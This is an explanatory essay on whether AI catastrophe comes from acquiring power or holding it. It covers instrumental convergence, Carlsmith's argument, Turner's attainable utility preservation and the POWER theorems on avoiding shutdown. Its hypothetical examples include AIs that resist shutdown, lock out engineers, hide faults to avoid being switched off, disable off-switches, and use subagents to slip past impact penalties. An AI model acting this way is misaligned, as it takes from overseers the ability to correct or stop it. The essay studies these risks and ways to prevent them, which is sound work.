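# Is AI catastrophe driven by acquiring power or by holding it?

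## What is the difference between acquiring power and holding it?

Researchers who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually use "power-seeking" to mean behaviour by which an AI system gains power that its designers did not intend it to have, or keeps power that people want to take away. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about such behaviour since the late 2000s. Many of them regard it as a likely way for advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to steer their own future. They worry mostly about misaligned systems, which have goals or behaviour that their designers did not intend and that conflict with human interests.

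The term covers both a kind of conduct, such as breaking into a data centre, and the position that the conduct leads to, such as being able to switch off a country's hospitals. A system could hold that position without having broken into anything, because a government put it in charge of them. So it is not obvious whether people should fear the conduct or the position. An AI might do enormous damage during a failed bid for control, or it might gain control of most of what matters through a long series of contracts that everybody signed willingly.

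### Four stages

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goals. This is close to the usage of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who counts as power whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. (Alexander Turner and colleagues have a formal measure, POWER, of how well an agent in a given state could do, on average, across many possible goals.)

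*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three senses of the everyday word "power". Resource control is command over things that matter to humanity, including other people's actions. Goal robustness is being well placed to reach a particular goal whatever goes wrong. If two people are taking a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of it. An agent has goal-agnostic power if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still expect it to succeed. Someone can have a lot of resource control but little goal robustness for a particular goal. The presidency of the United States, for example, brings immense resource control but hinders anyone who wants to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing think a capable AI would predictably try to make its plans robust, but they are much less sure that it would seek resource control, the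 sense that matters most for human survival.

An agent acquires power when it acts to gain resources, access or influence it did not have. It retains power when it acts to keep what it has, for example by avoiding shutdown. It uses power when it draws on it to bring something about. It holds power whenever it has it, however it got it and whether or not it does anything with it. Acquiring, retaining and using are acts, while holding is a condition, so an heir can hold a fortune without having done anything to get it. A single act can both acquire and retain power. For example, an AI that copies itself onto a second server gains a server and protects itself against deletion.

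### Instrumental convergence

The standard reason for expecting an AI to acquire or retain power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any final goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot picks its actions by how much chess they lead to, so it will resist being turned off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also break into other machines, copy itself and steal, because more computers would help its play. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the list to robbing banks and adds that a system that gets resources sooner can use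 them for longer and keep rivals from having them.

The chess robot is holding power when it resists being switched off, and acquiring power when it steals. The distinction does not matter to the argument, because both behaviors follow from the same reasoning about what leads to more chess. However, the harm in the example comes from the stealing, since nobody is worse off merely because a chess robot has a lot of computers.

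In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The first two are ways of retaining power, and the others are mainly ways of acquiring it. Trying to retain power can also lead an agent to acquire more. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, partly to build stronger defences around the planet, so even a goal of pure safekeeping would lead to unlimited acquisition. This argument assumes that acquisition takes few resources, and other agents of similar power complicate it in ways Bostrom thinks nobody yet fully understands.

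Neither author emphasized the word "power". Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that later writers made it central, and that most of the proposed convergent goals fit under it. An agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and resources add to what an agent can do. Resisting a shutdown and robbing a bank therefore both came to be described as pursuing power.

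Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the step from "useful" to "pursued". Bostrom's formulation claims both that certain things would help agents with many different goals and that agents will therefore probably pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To argue for catastrophe, one must show something stronger still, that agents will probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. But his objection is about how agents will act, so even if it is right, it offers little reassurance about power that people give to an AI without the AI having to pursue it.

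### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad's main target is a six-premise argument from Carlsmith's report, in which each premise assumes the ones before it. In plain words, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining and maintaining power over people would do for them.
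2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, say more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
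6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this kind at roughly 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

His definition of misaligned power-seeking covers active efforts to "gain and maintain" power in ways the designers did not intend, so stealing computing power and refusing to be shut down both count. He includes both gaining and maintaining power because a system that does neither may still cause a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. That seems right for most systems in use. But it is less reassuring the more power a system already has, and the definition sets no limit on that.

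In the argument, the catastrophe is a condition in which people no longer have power, and power-seeking explains how they lose it. A reader could accept that permanent disempowerment would be terrible and still think it more likely to have another cause.

In a later essay on when going rogue would be rational for an AI, Carlsmith does separate the two. He divides a successful bid for power into the "path", which is what the AI has to do to get and secure the power, and the "pay-out", which is the power it ends up with. He gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. The path involves lying and stealing, and the pay-out is ten million dollars to spend under a false name in another country. She might want the money but still balk at the lying. The path can also affect the pay-out. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of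 the same analysis, gives the example of someone who would like to rule a flourishing kingdom but could only take it with nuclear weapons, and so would end up ruling a wasteland.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Tarsney lists three reasons why a superhuman AI that valued power might be catastrophic. First, its success in getting power might disempower humanity, which might itself be a catastrophe. Second, it might then use its power to achieve its final goals, which might be terrible for people; the stock example is an AI that turns all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Third, the best means of getting power might be catastrophic, such as killing or enslaving everyone so that nobody can threaten the AI later.

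If disempowerment is itself the catastrophe, the harm lies in the power the AI holds, however it got that power. If the catastrophe comes from the AI pursuing its final goals, the harm depends on the AI both holding power and using it. The harm lies in acquiring power only when the means of acquiring it are catastrophic. For example, an AI that killed everyone to gain power and broke down the next morning would have done all of the harm despite holding power for less than a day.

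Acquiring power and holding it overlap somewhat. Killing people so that they cannot threaten one's power later is as much a way of keeping power as of acquiring it. And an AI able to kill everyone must already hold a great deal of power, so even a catastrophe caused by acquiring power requires holding some first.

### An AI that runs the grid

Carlsmith gives an example of misalignment that does not threaten humanity's future. An AI runs an electrical grid, and its designers intend it to supply town A and town B. During certain storms, a problem with its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A. People in town B may suffer badly, but the AI has not hacked into extra computers to serve town A better or resisted anyone who tried to take the grid away from it.

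Suppose the grid serves a whole country and the same flawed system at first only forecasts demand. It acquires power when it gets the passwords to the switching stations, which nobody meant it to have. From then on it holds power over the supply, even while the lights are still on everywhere. It retains that power by locking out engineers who try to change the passwords. It uses the power when it cuts off town B during a storm. The cut is what hurts people, but it could not have happened without the passwords, and the lockout can turn a one-night blackout into a month-long one.

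If the government gives the system the passwords, the system has not acquired power in the sense used here, because it did not act to get them, but town B still loses electricity. The system does the harm by using power it was given. If it does not resist, the engineers take back control in the morning, and Carlsmith's reason for worrying less about such systems holds up. The idea that existing power limits the harm is weaker here, because the system already controls a national grid. In a hard winter, many people could die before anyone worked out what was wrong.

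In another version, the system tries to get the passwords and fails. It sends faulty commands to force its way in, equipment burns out, and the operators have to black out half the country to stop it. They then unplug it, leaving it with less power than it started with. The attempt to acquire power caused all the harm, but someone who compared only who held power before and after would find no AI takeover to explain that harm.

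An AI system could have complete control of the electricity supply, which nobody could take back, and still keep every town supplied for a hundred years, so that nobody freezes. The harm, if there is one, is that people have electricity only as long as the system keeps providing it. Levinstein and Rushing similarly say that if an AI controlled enough resources, humanity would exist "only at its pleasure". They also note that someone who could become king of the world but chooses not to is still powerful, though less so than an actual king, who can direct resources more easily.

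One objection to the hundred quiet years is that they were dangerous. Bostrom warns that an AI which cooperates because cooperation serves its goals would turn on people as soon as circumstances changed. On this view, a system's holding power is bad only because of how the system might use it, so a perfectly reliable system would be no problem. The other objection is that people have lost something even if the system never fails them, because the decision is no longer theirs. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that systems beyond human control impose on people, though he does not assume that humans should always keep power. Choosing between these objections depends on what makes disempowerment bad, which we can't determine from the grid example.

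### Causing harm and predicting it

The discussion so far has been about causes, which can be tested by removing one stage and seeing whether the harm disappears. The people who run a grid may care more about predicting harm, and the best warning sign need not be the cause. An AI that secretly copies a password hurts nobody by doing so, but few things would be more alarming to find in the logs. Full control of the switching stations makes a national blackout possible, but it may be a poor warning sign, since a perfectly reliable controller would have it too.

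Levinstein and Rushing's senses of power follow the same distinction. Resource control is the kind that could harm people. They consider goal-agnostic power, which depends on what an observer knows, less directly tied to existential risk and more useful for forecasting.

Tarsney proves that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, we cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. In many situations, then, predicting that the agent will pick the option with more power tells us nothing about what it will do. The prediction is more useful when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI's position is therefore part of the evidence about its future conduct, which makes acquiring and holding power harder to separate in a forecast than in an account of causes.

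If AI catastrophe comes mostly from acquiring power, or if acquiring power is the best warning of it, then people need to watch for stolen passwords, unauthorised copies and attempts to get more computing power. Such monitoring would not flag the AI to which the government handed the grid. If the harm comes from holding power, someone has to add up everything a system could do, whoever authorised it, and limit the total even if the system has never misbehaved. One way is a capability cap, which limits what AI systems are able to do or the computing power used to build them. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI is able to do "option control" and shaping what it is motivated to do "motivation control". He expects both to stay useful, much as societies prevent theft partly with locks and partly by teaching children that stealing is wrong. A government that gives an AI irrevocable control of the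 grid gives up option control over that power.

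## Would an AI that gained no power be safe?

If catastrophe comes from acquiring power, an AI that acquired none should be safe even if its goals were badly wrong. Designers could put off the hard problem of giving it the right goals and concentrate on keeping it about as powerful as it already is. Alexander Turner, the computer scientist who led the work on POWER, spent several years studying this approach. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he accepts that we do not know how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests and asks whether people could still build smart agents that have a limited impact on the world and do not seek power on their own.

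### Accidents and adversaries

Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. Carlsmith calls this kind of damage passive. A misaligned AI that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with more intelligence than they have. He allows that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison than nuclear contamination, but they don't plan either.

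An AI that does not seek power is more like the nuclear plant. Its existing power limits the harm it can do, and it will not resist being stopped, so Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

The argument that an AI must gain power to cause a catastrophe works well for systems that start with little. A faulty loan-approval program can ruin the customers of one bank. To ruin a whole economy, it would need control of far more lending, and it would have to keep running after people noticed the harm. Power-seeking could lead the program to bring about both. Otherwise, people would have to give it that control and then leave it running.

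The argument is less convincing when harm happens faster than people can correct it. An AI with authority to launch missiles could do its worst damage in an hour without gaining any power. The argument also does not cover an AI that gains no new power but locks out the engineers who try to switch it off.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020; TurnTrout is Turner's username) makes a bolder claim, that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a goal's optimal policies are the ones that achieve it best. The conjecture is therefore about what would best achieve a goal, which a less capable system might not do.

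Turner uses "catastrophe" for anything that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe does this to agents with many different goals, as an asteroid strike would to humans, trout and paperclip-making robots. He thinks most human catastrophes are objective. Human values may be fragile. Without the value we place on avoiding boredom, for example, the future might consist of one experience replayed forever. But he thinks our ability to get what we value is less fragile, since people with energy, resources, time and competence can build a better future.

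He derives the conjecture from two claims: humans' long-term prospects remain reasonably good while they control the future, and other agents' only realistic reason to take that control is to gain power for their own goals. To show why they would take it, he imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for having power. Their reward functions are identical, but each could do better by dethroning the other, because they cannot both be king. Most agents want something other than power itself, but they compete for the same resources, so he thinks the reasoning carries over.

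In discussion with readers, Turner went further and agreed that seeking power, rather than having it, is probably what causes catastrophe. He argued that if another agent already has a lot of power and the result isn't already catastrophic for us, its continued existence makes little difference, because the bad things come with a change in who has the power.

How much this proves depends on the definition of catastrophe. Andrew Jacob Sauer objected in a comment that Turner's definition seems less about harm than about taking control away from humans, which would happen even if a friendly AI took over. Turner replied that a powerful agent that helps you get what you want has not destroyed your ability to get it. On that view, the AI that keeps every town's lights on for a hundred years has caused no catastrophe, though anyone who objects to depending on it would disagree.

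Turner names several exceptions. Some unaligned goals are harmless, such as one best achieved by doing nothing. An AI that valued hurting people would lead to catastrophe even if power were no help with anything else. An AI mismanaging a power grid could set off a nuclear war. He also leaves out structural risk, which comes from the wider effects of many people deploying such systems.

The grid is the hardest of these to reconcile with the view that only acquisition matters, because the AI does the damage with power it already has. Turner can set it aside because the conjecture covers only the best ways to achieve a goal, and starting a nuclear war by mistake would rarely be one of them. That limit is fair for a claim about optimal policies, but it means the conjecture doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by a powerful system's mistake. Even the goal of doing nothing isn't always harmless.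 A commenter called Pattern pointed out that giving this goal to an asteroid-defence system at a critical moment could be catastrophic. People would die because they had relied on the system, even though it gained no power.

Joe Collman also objected to the words "because of". People teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, he wrote, but they wouldn't necessarily live if they had oxygen, since they would still be in a vacuum. Similarly, power-seeking might be what usually makes a bad goal catastrophic without being the only thing that could. Collman proposed a stronger wording, that if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, it is because of power-seeking. He thought TurnTrout meant this, and worried that readers would accept the weak version and then draw conclusions that need the strong one.

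Turner meant the strong version, and the safety method he built on the conjecture depends on it. If every catastrophic optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic because of power-seeking, then an agent with no incentive to gain power has no catastrophic optimal policy. But nobody has proved the strong version. Removing the incentive also changes which policies are optimal. The new ones are the best the agent can find without gaining power, as measured by the designers, and whether they are harmless depends on the measure the designers chose.

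### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's measure predates the conjecture, and he first used it for a more modest purpose. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) considered a factory robot with a slightly wrong goal, which breaks expensive equipment before its designers can correct it. Broken equipment, spilled paint and injured workers make many different goals harder to achieve. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is. They called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP), where attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current situation.

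The designers replace the agent's ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* with an adjusted one:

Adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals *i*, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals *i*, of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the assigned task, which may be mistaken. The designers also supply auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts.

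Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could expect 10 points on either if it did nothing now. Picking up a master key would raise its expected score on one goal to 14 and lower the other to 9, because fetching the key takes time. The penalty is 4 + 1 = 5, and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, taking the key subtracts 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17 points, from the agent's reward. The agent will take the key only if it adds more than that to its task reward. Gains and losses both add to the penalty, so the penalty can be large even when the agent's average ability, which is what POWER measures, has barely changed.

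Turner and colleagues measure an agent's impact by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. An agent that compared the world with its starting state would count the moving hands of a clock as an impact. One that compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted could have a reason to undo its own work. The paper's example is a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot has an incentive to collect the reward and then throw the vase away. Comparing at each step penalizes the robot once for the rescue and never penalizes it for doing nothing.

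### What the experiments found

They tested AUP in five small grid games. In three, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate into a corner (options), bumping into a person (damage) or disabling its own off-switch (correction). In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back (offset), and in the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet moving towards a person (interference). A planning agent with a perfect model of the game and randomly generated auxiliary goals passed all five. The table shows how it compared with variants and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach.

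| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, learning by trial and error | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
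| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The trial-and-error agent failed the off-switch game because it looked only one step ahead. It has two moves to disable the switch, so it appears to give up almost nothing by waiting until the second. With the discounting used in the experiments, and survival as the only auxiliary goal, disabling the switch on the first move adds a penalty of only 1, although the true difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. This agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those values it also did not finish its task, because reaching the goal ended the game and left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal.

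*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, AUP earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. Results were mixed on other tasks. AUP cut side effects by only a quarter on a task of removing red cells, and on another task it earned less reward than the ordinary agent while still causing 63 percent of the side effects. A cruder penalty for changing any cell led to fewer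 side effects than AUP on both of those tasks, but also to less reward. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later adapted the penalty to language-model agents by comparing overseers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious default.

These experiments are decent evidence that the penalty makes simple agents more careful, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. In SafeLife, nobody loses control of anything, and only the off-switch game involves an agent keeping power that people want to take away. Turner has also added a warning to his posts that they treat a reward function as if it specified an agent's goal. He now considers this a misconception and thinks reward shapes what a system learns during training. A system trained with a penalty on gaining power might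 therefore avoid power only in the situations it was trained on.

Turner expected the penalty to suit limited tasks, such as construction or perhaps answering questions, but to make agents uncompetitive at many others. He conceded that it hinders well-meaning agents as much as bad ones. An agent that cannot gain much power cannot protect the world from a rival AI that can, so developers would be under pressure to relax the penalty.

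### A powerful agent that does nothing

AUP's penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so it is zero when the agent does nothing, however much power the agent has. An AI that already runs the national grid is not penalized for running it, provided that its control would continue if it did nothing. This makes sense if the harm comes from changes in power, but AUP does not measure harm that comes from holding it.

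The original formula even penalizes an agent less for gaining power when it already has a lot. Suppose the agent with the master key could already expect 1,000 points on each auxiliary goal instead of 10. The key still changes its abilities by 5 points, but the scale is now 2,000, so the penalty falls from about 0.17 points to less than 0.002. Turner noticed this problem. He thought the last steps towards total control were more likely than the early ones to involve taking power away from people, so the penalty would be weakest where it mattered most.

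In 2020 he proposed a revised version that drops the auxiliary goals and measures how much an action improves the agent's future prospects on its own main goal, since agents normally want power to do better at that goal. It counts only improvements, and divides them by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step instead of acting optimally. An agent that is already powerful no longer gets a smaller penalty. But an idle agent still gets no penalty, because doing nothing is still the baseline.

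### Gains, losses and the off-switch

Penalizing only gains affects how an agent responds to shutdown. Suppose engineers are about to switch an AI off. Blocking them would let it achieve far more on almost any goal than doing nothing would, so blocking them is a gain. A penalty on losses alone doesn't cover this, which is why the losses-only agent failed the off-switch game. A penalty on all changes does cover it, and so does a penalty on gains alone, provided the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

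Suppose that nobody plans to switch the AI off, but it has found a fault in itself and knows that reporting the fault would lead to a shutdown. If it reports the fault, it will lose nearly all the abilities it would keep by staying quiet. A penalty on all changes in its abilities therefore discourages reporting, while a penalty on gains alone does not. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent with a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to shut itself down. Penalising all changes serves the second aim but risks making the agent protect the power it already has.

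When Turner tested the revised penalty in the off-switch game, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the original one-step agent did so whenever λ was 1 or less. This is only one small game, but the result suggests that designers could make an agent accept correction without making the penalty so heavy that the agent does no work.

Penalising an AI only for gaining power leaves destruction unpunished. A reader of Turner's posts imagined a health assistant whose goal was so badly specified that it scored best when its patient was dead, because a dead patient cannot get sick. Killing the patient would not make the assistant more powerful, and would probably get it switched off. Turner answered that agents mostly have a reason to kill only when killing brings them power, and that one death, however bad, is not a catastrophe in his sense. This answer works for an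 assistant with one patient, but not for an AI that a government has put in charge of everyone's medicines, because that AI could kill millions without gaining any power.

### Handing power to another system

An agent can also avoid the penalty by building another agent to do the work. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot itself could reach a red button. This robot builds a second one and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then act without restriction. The second robot can't get in the way during those two turns, so the first could still reach the red button just as quickly, and building the second incurs no penalty. After that, the first robot does nothing, which also incurs no penalty, while the second roams the grid.

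Comparing the world with one in which the first robot had never acted only partly closes the loophole. A penalty on losses then works well, because the first robot cannot cripple itself without penalty unless the second keeps obeying it. But the first robot can still avoid a penalty on gains by sending out a second robot that it does not command, which can go where the first could not go without being penalized. If the first could give the second orders, the second's abilities would count as its own, so it escapes the penalty by giving up some control. When the penalty covers all changes, the first robot needs partial control of the second to avoid it, like a person who carries little cash but keeps a bank card.

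Using a second robot is only one way for an agent to avoid the penalty. It can also restrict its own future actions, for instance by making itself unable to turn towards the red button as it walks past. This turns a rule against being *able* to do something into a much weaker rule against *doing* it. With the second robot, the machines on the grid can do more than before, although the penalty never registered a gain. The conjecture can still hold, since power was transferred, but a penalty that tracks one agent's abilities may not detect the transfer.

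### Does an agent that could gain power already have it?

One reader objected to Turner that if an agent can become more able to achieve its goal, it seems to have that ability already. A burglar who can pick any lock in town could be said to have access to every house before he leaves home. If so, he gains no power by breaking in, and a penalty on gaining power would not apply to him.

Turner replied that being able to get 10 points from one's current position is very different from having taken over the planet and being fairly sure of getting 100. The penalty is meant to stop an agent from moving from the first position to the second. This answers the objection for ordinary agents, which cannot be sure a plan will work until they have carried it out.

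It is less satisfactory for an agent that plans perfectly in a world without chance. Such an agent already knows that its takeover will succeed, so its estimate of its prospects hardly changes as it carries out the plan. When another reader raised this objection, Turner replied that the power people have in mind depends on opportunities that are easy to exploit, such as those a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. By that standard, an AI gains power when it gains a fortune, even if it always knew that it would. But neither of his formulas captures this intuitive idea of power. The original version's random auxiliary goals come closer to capturing it, since the agent is not pursuing those goals and its prospects of achieving them can still change.

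Turner wrote that confining a superintelligence to a box barely reduces what it could achieve if it acted optimally. If that is right, the AI already holds most of the power that matters while it is in the box, and people watching for it to gain power would see no gain until it left.

### Measuring people's power instead

Every version of AUP measures what the AI can do. A measure of what people can do would show a loss of power even when no machine had measurably gained any. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that research on side effects has mostly been about passive things, such as objects that are broken or unreachable. It studies bystanders who act in the same environment, and counts a drop in their influence over future states as a loss of agency.

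*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that only gives advice. The paper requires its measure of the AI's power to be zero when the messages have no effect, and equal to that of an AI that acts directly when the person always complies. An adviser could therefore become as powerful as an AI that acts directly without changing the kind of messages it sends, because its client stopped questioning them. The paper measures the person's power separately, because a single measure could miss a message that changes nothing at the time but closes off options.

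Designers could also give the AI the goal of increasing human power. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), such an agent would accept correction and ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes. But it might also manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, though only when doing so increased human power overall. The paper leaves open whether such behavior would then be undesirable.

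## What do the theorems about power-seeking prove?

When Turner first tested attainable utility preservation, he did not know why it worked. It was not obvious that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals would also leave alone the things people care about. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that he looked for an explanation in very small environments and realized he was also studying instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned what he found into theorems.

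The theorems support the claim that, for most goals, a very capable agent would avoid losing options, and in particular would avoid shutdown. The paper's title suggests a broader claim, that such an agent will acquire power. The two claims differ because of how Turner and colleagues define power.

### POWER belongs to a situation

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of repeated choice. A process has a finite list of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a list of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value. A policy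 is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total on average.

Turner and colleagues define POWER as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total that an optimal agent would earn on reward function R starting in state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too. POWER depends on which reward functions the user chooses to average over. If all of them rewarded only being switched off, the off state would have the most POWER.

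POWER therefore measures what an agent holds in a given state. One action "seeks more POWER" than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Because this definition only compares actions, an agent can seek POWER even when both actions would reduce its POWER, by choosing the one that reduces it less.

### A junction with three exits

The paper's main example is an agent at a junction. It can go right, go left or shut itself down permanently, and it can never return to the junction. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either one indefinitely. The room on the left also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must return to it immediately after visiting the other.

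If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then as γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters. A single random number averages 1/2, the higher of two averages 2/3, and the highest of four averages 4/5. An agent that is off stays in one state, so its POWER is 0.5. In the right room, it can pick the better of two states, so its POWER is 0.667. In the left room, it can stay put or alternate between the states and collect their average, so its POWER is 7/12, or 0.583. At the junction, the agent can still reach all of these options. It can choose among four states to stay in, so its POWER is at least 0.80, and the option of alternating raises it to about 0.81.

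| Where the agent is | POWER | Share of random reward functions for which going there is best |
|---|---|---|
| At the junction | 0.81 | |
| In the right room | 0.667 | 47% |
| In the left room | 0.583 | 29% |
| Switched off | 0.5 | 24% |

Going right is POWER-seeking compared with going left or shutting down, because it leaves the agent with more POWER than either. But the agent still has less POWER in the right room than it had at the junction.

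### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues do not need the rewards to be random. They take any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling which state gets which reward. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to both states in the left room and 0 to everything else, so the agent should go left. If the rewards of the two rooms are swapped, it should go right. The right room contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the left room, so this swap turns each reward function that favours left into a different one that favours right. Therefore, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour right as favour left. Swapping does not always turn a function that favours right into one that favours left, because the right room has an extra place to stay.

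*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a smaller example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can be killed by a nearby ghost now, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and survival is best in the other four.

"Most" here means most reshuffled versions, counted equally, not most of the goals that engineers would choose or that training would produce. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that gives no bad incentive.

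### Avoiding shutdown

The argument about copies works for every discount rate, but few environments contain exact copies. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely useful result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent only has to compare the states, or cycles of states, in which it could remain forever. If there are at least three states where it could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it better to end up somewhere else.

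An agent can pass through an ordinary resting place on its way elsewhere, as a robot can cross the middle of a room without staying there. But nothing follows shutdown, so an agent that wants to end up anywhere else must avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into the ghost now reaches one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

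The survival result depends on how the environment represents its endings. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same blank screen, with no score. Turner agreed that, under the theorem, the agent would then have no general reason to stay alive, because dying early and dying late would lead to the same screen. He suggested modelling agents that care slightly more about earlier rewards. That repair is reasonable, but the need for it shows that the result depends on more than dead players being unable to act.

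### Why an attainable gain is not a gain

The drop in POWER at the junction follows from a general feature of the definition. Suppose that an action takes the agent from state s to state s′ with certainty. From s, the agent could always go to s′ and then do as well as possible. So for every reward function:

V\*(s) ≥ R(s) + γV\*(s′)

Subtracting R(s), rescaling and averaging over reward functions gives:

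POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ) × average R(s′) + γ × POWER(s′)

POWER(s′) − POWER(s) ≤ (1 − γ) × [POWER(s′) − average R(s′)]

The bracket cannot be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, one certain step can therefore raise POWER by at most 0.01. This maximum approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one certain step, their POWER differs by no more than this maximum. A single step that cannot be reversed can still lower POWER by a large amount.

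If the AI that forecasts demand for the national grid could get the passwords to the switching stations in one step, with no risk of failure, it would acquire power in the ordinary sense when it got them. But its POWER would hardly change, because everything it could do with the passwords already counted towards its POWER before it had them.

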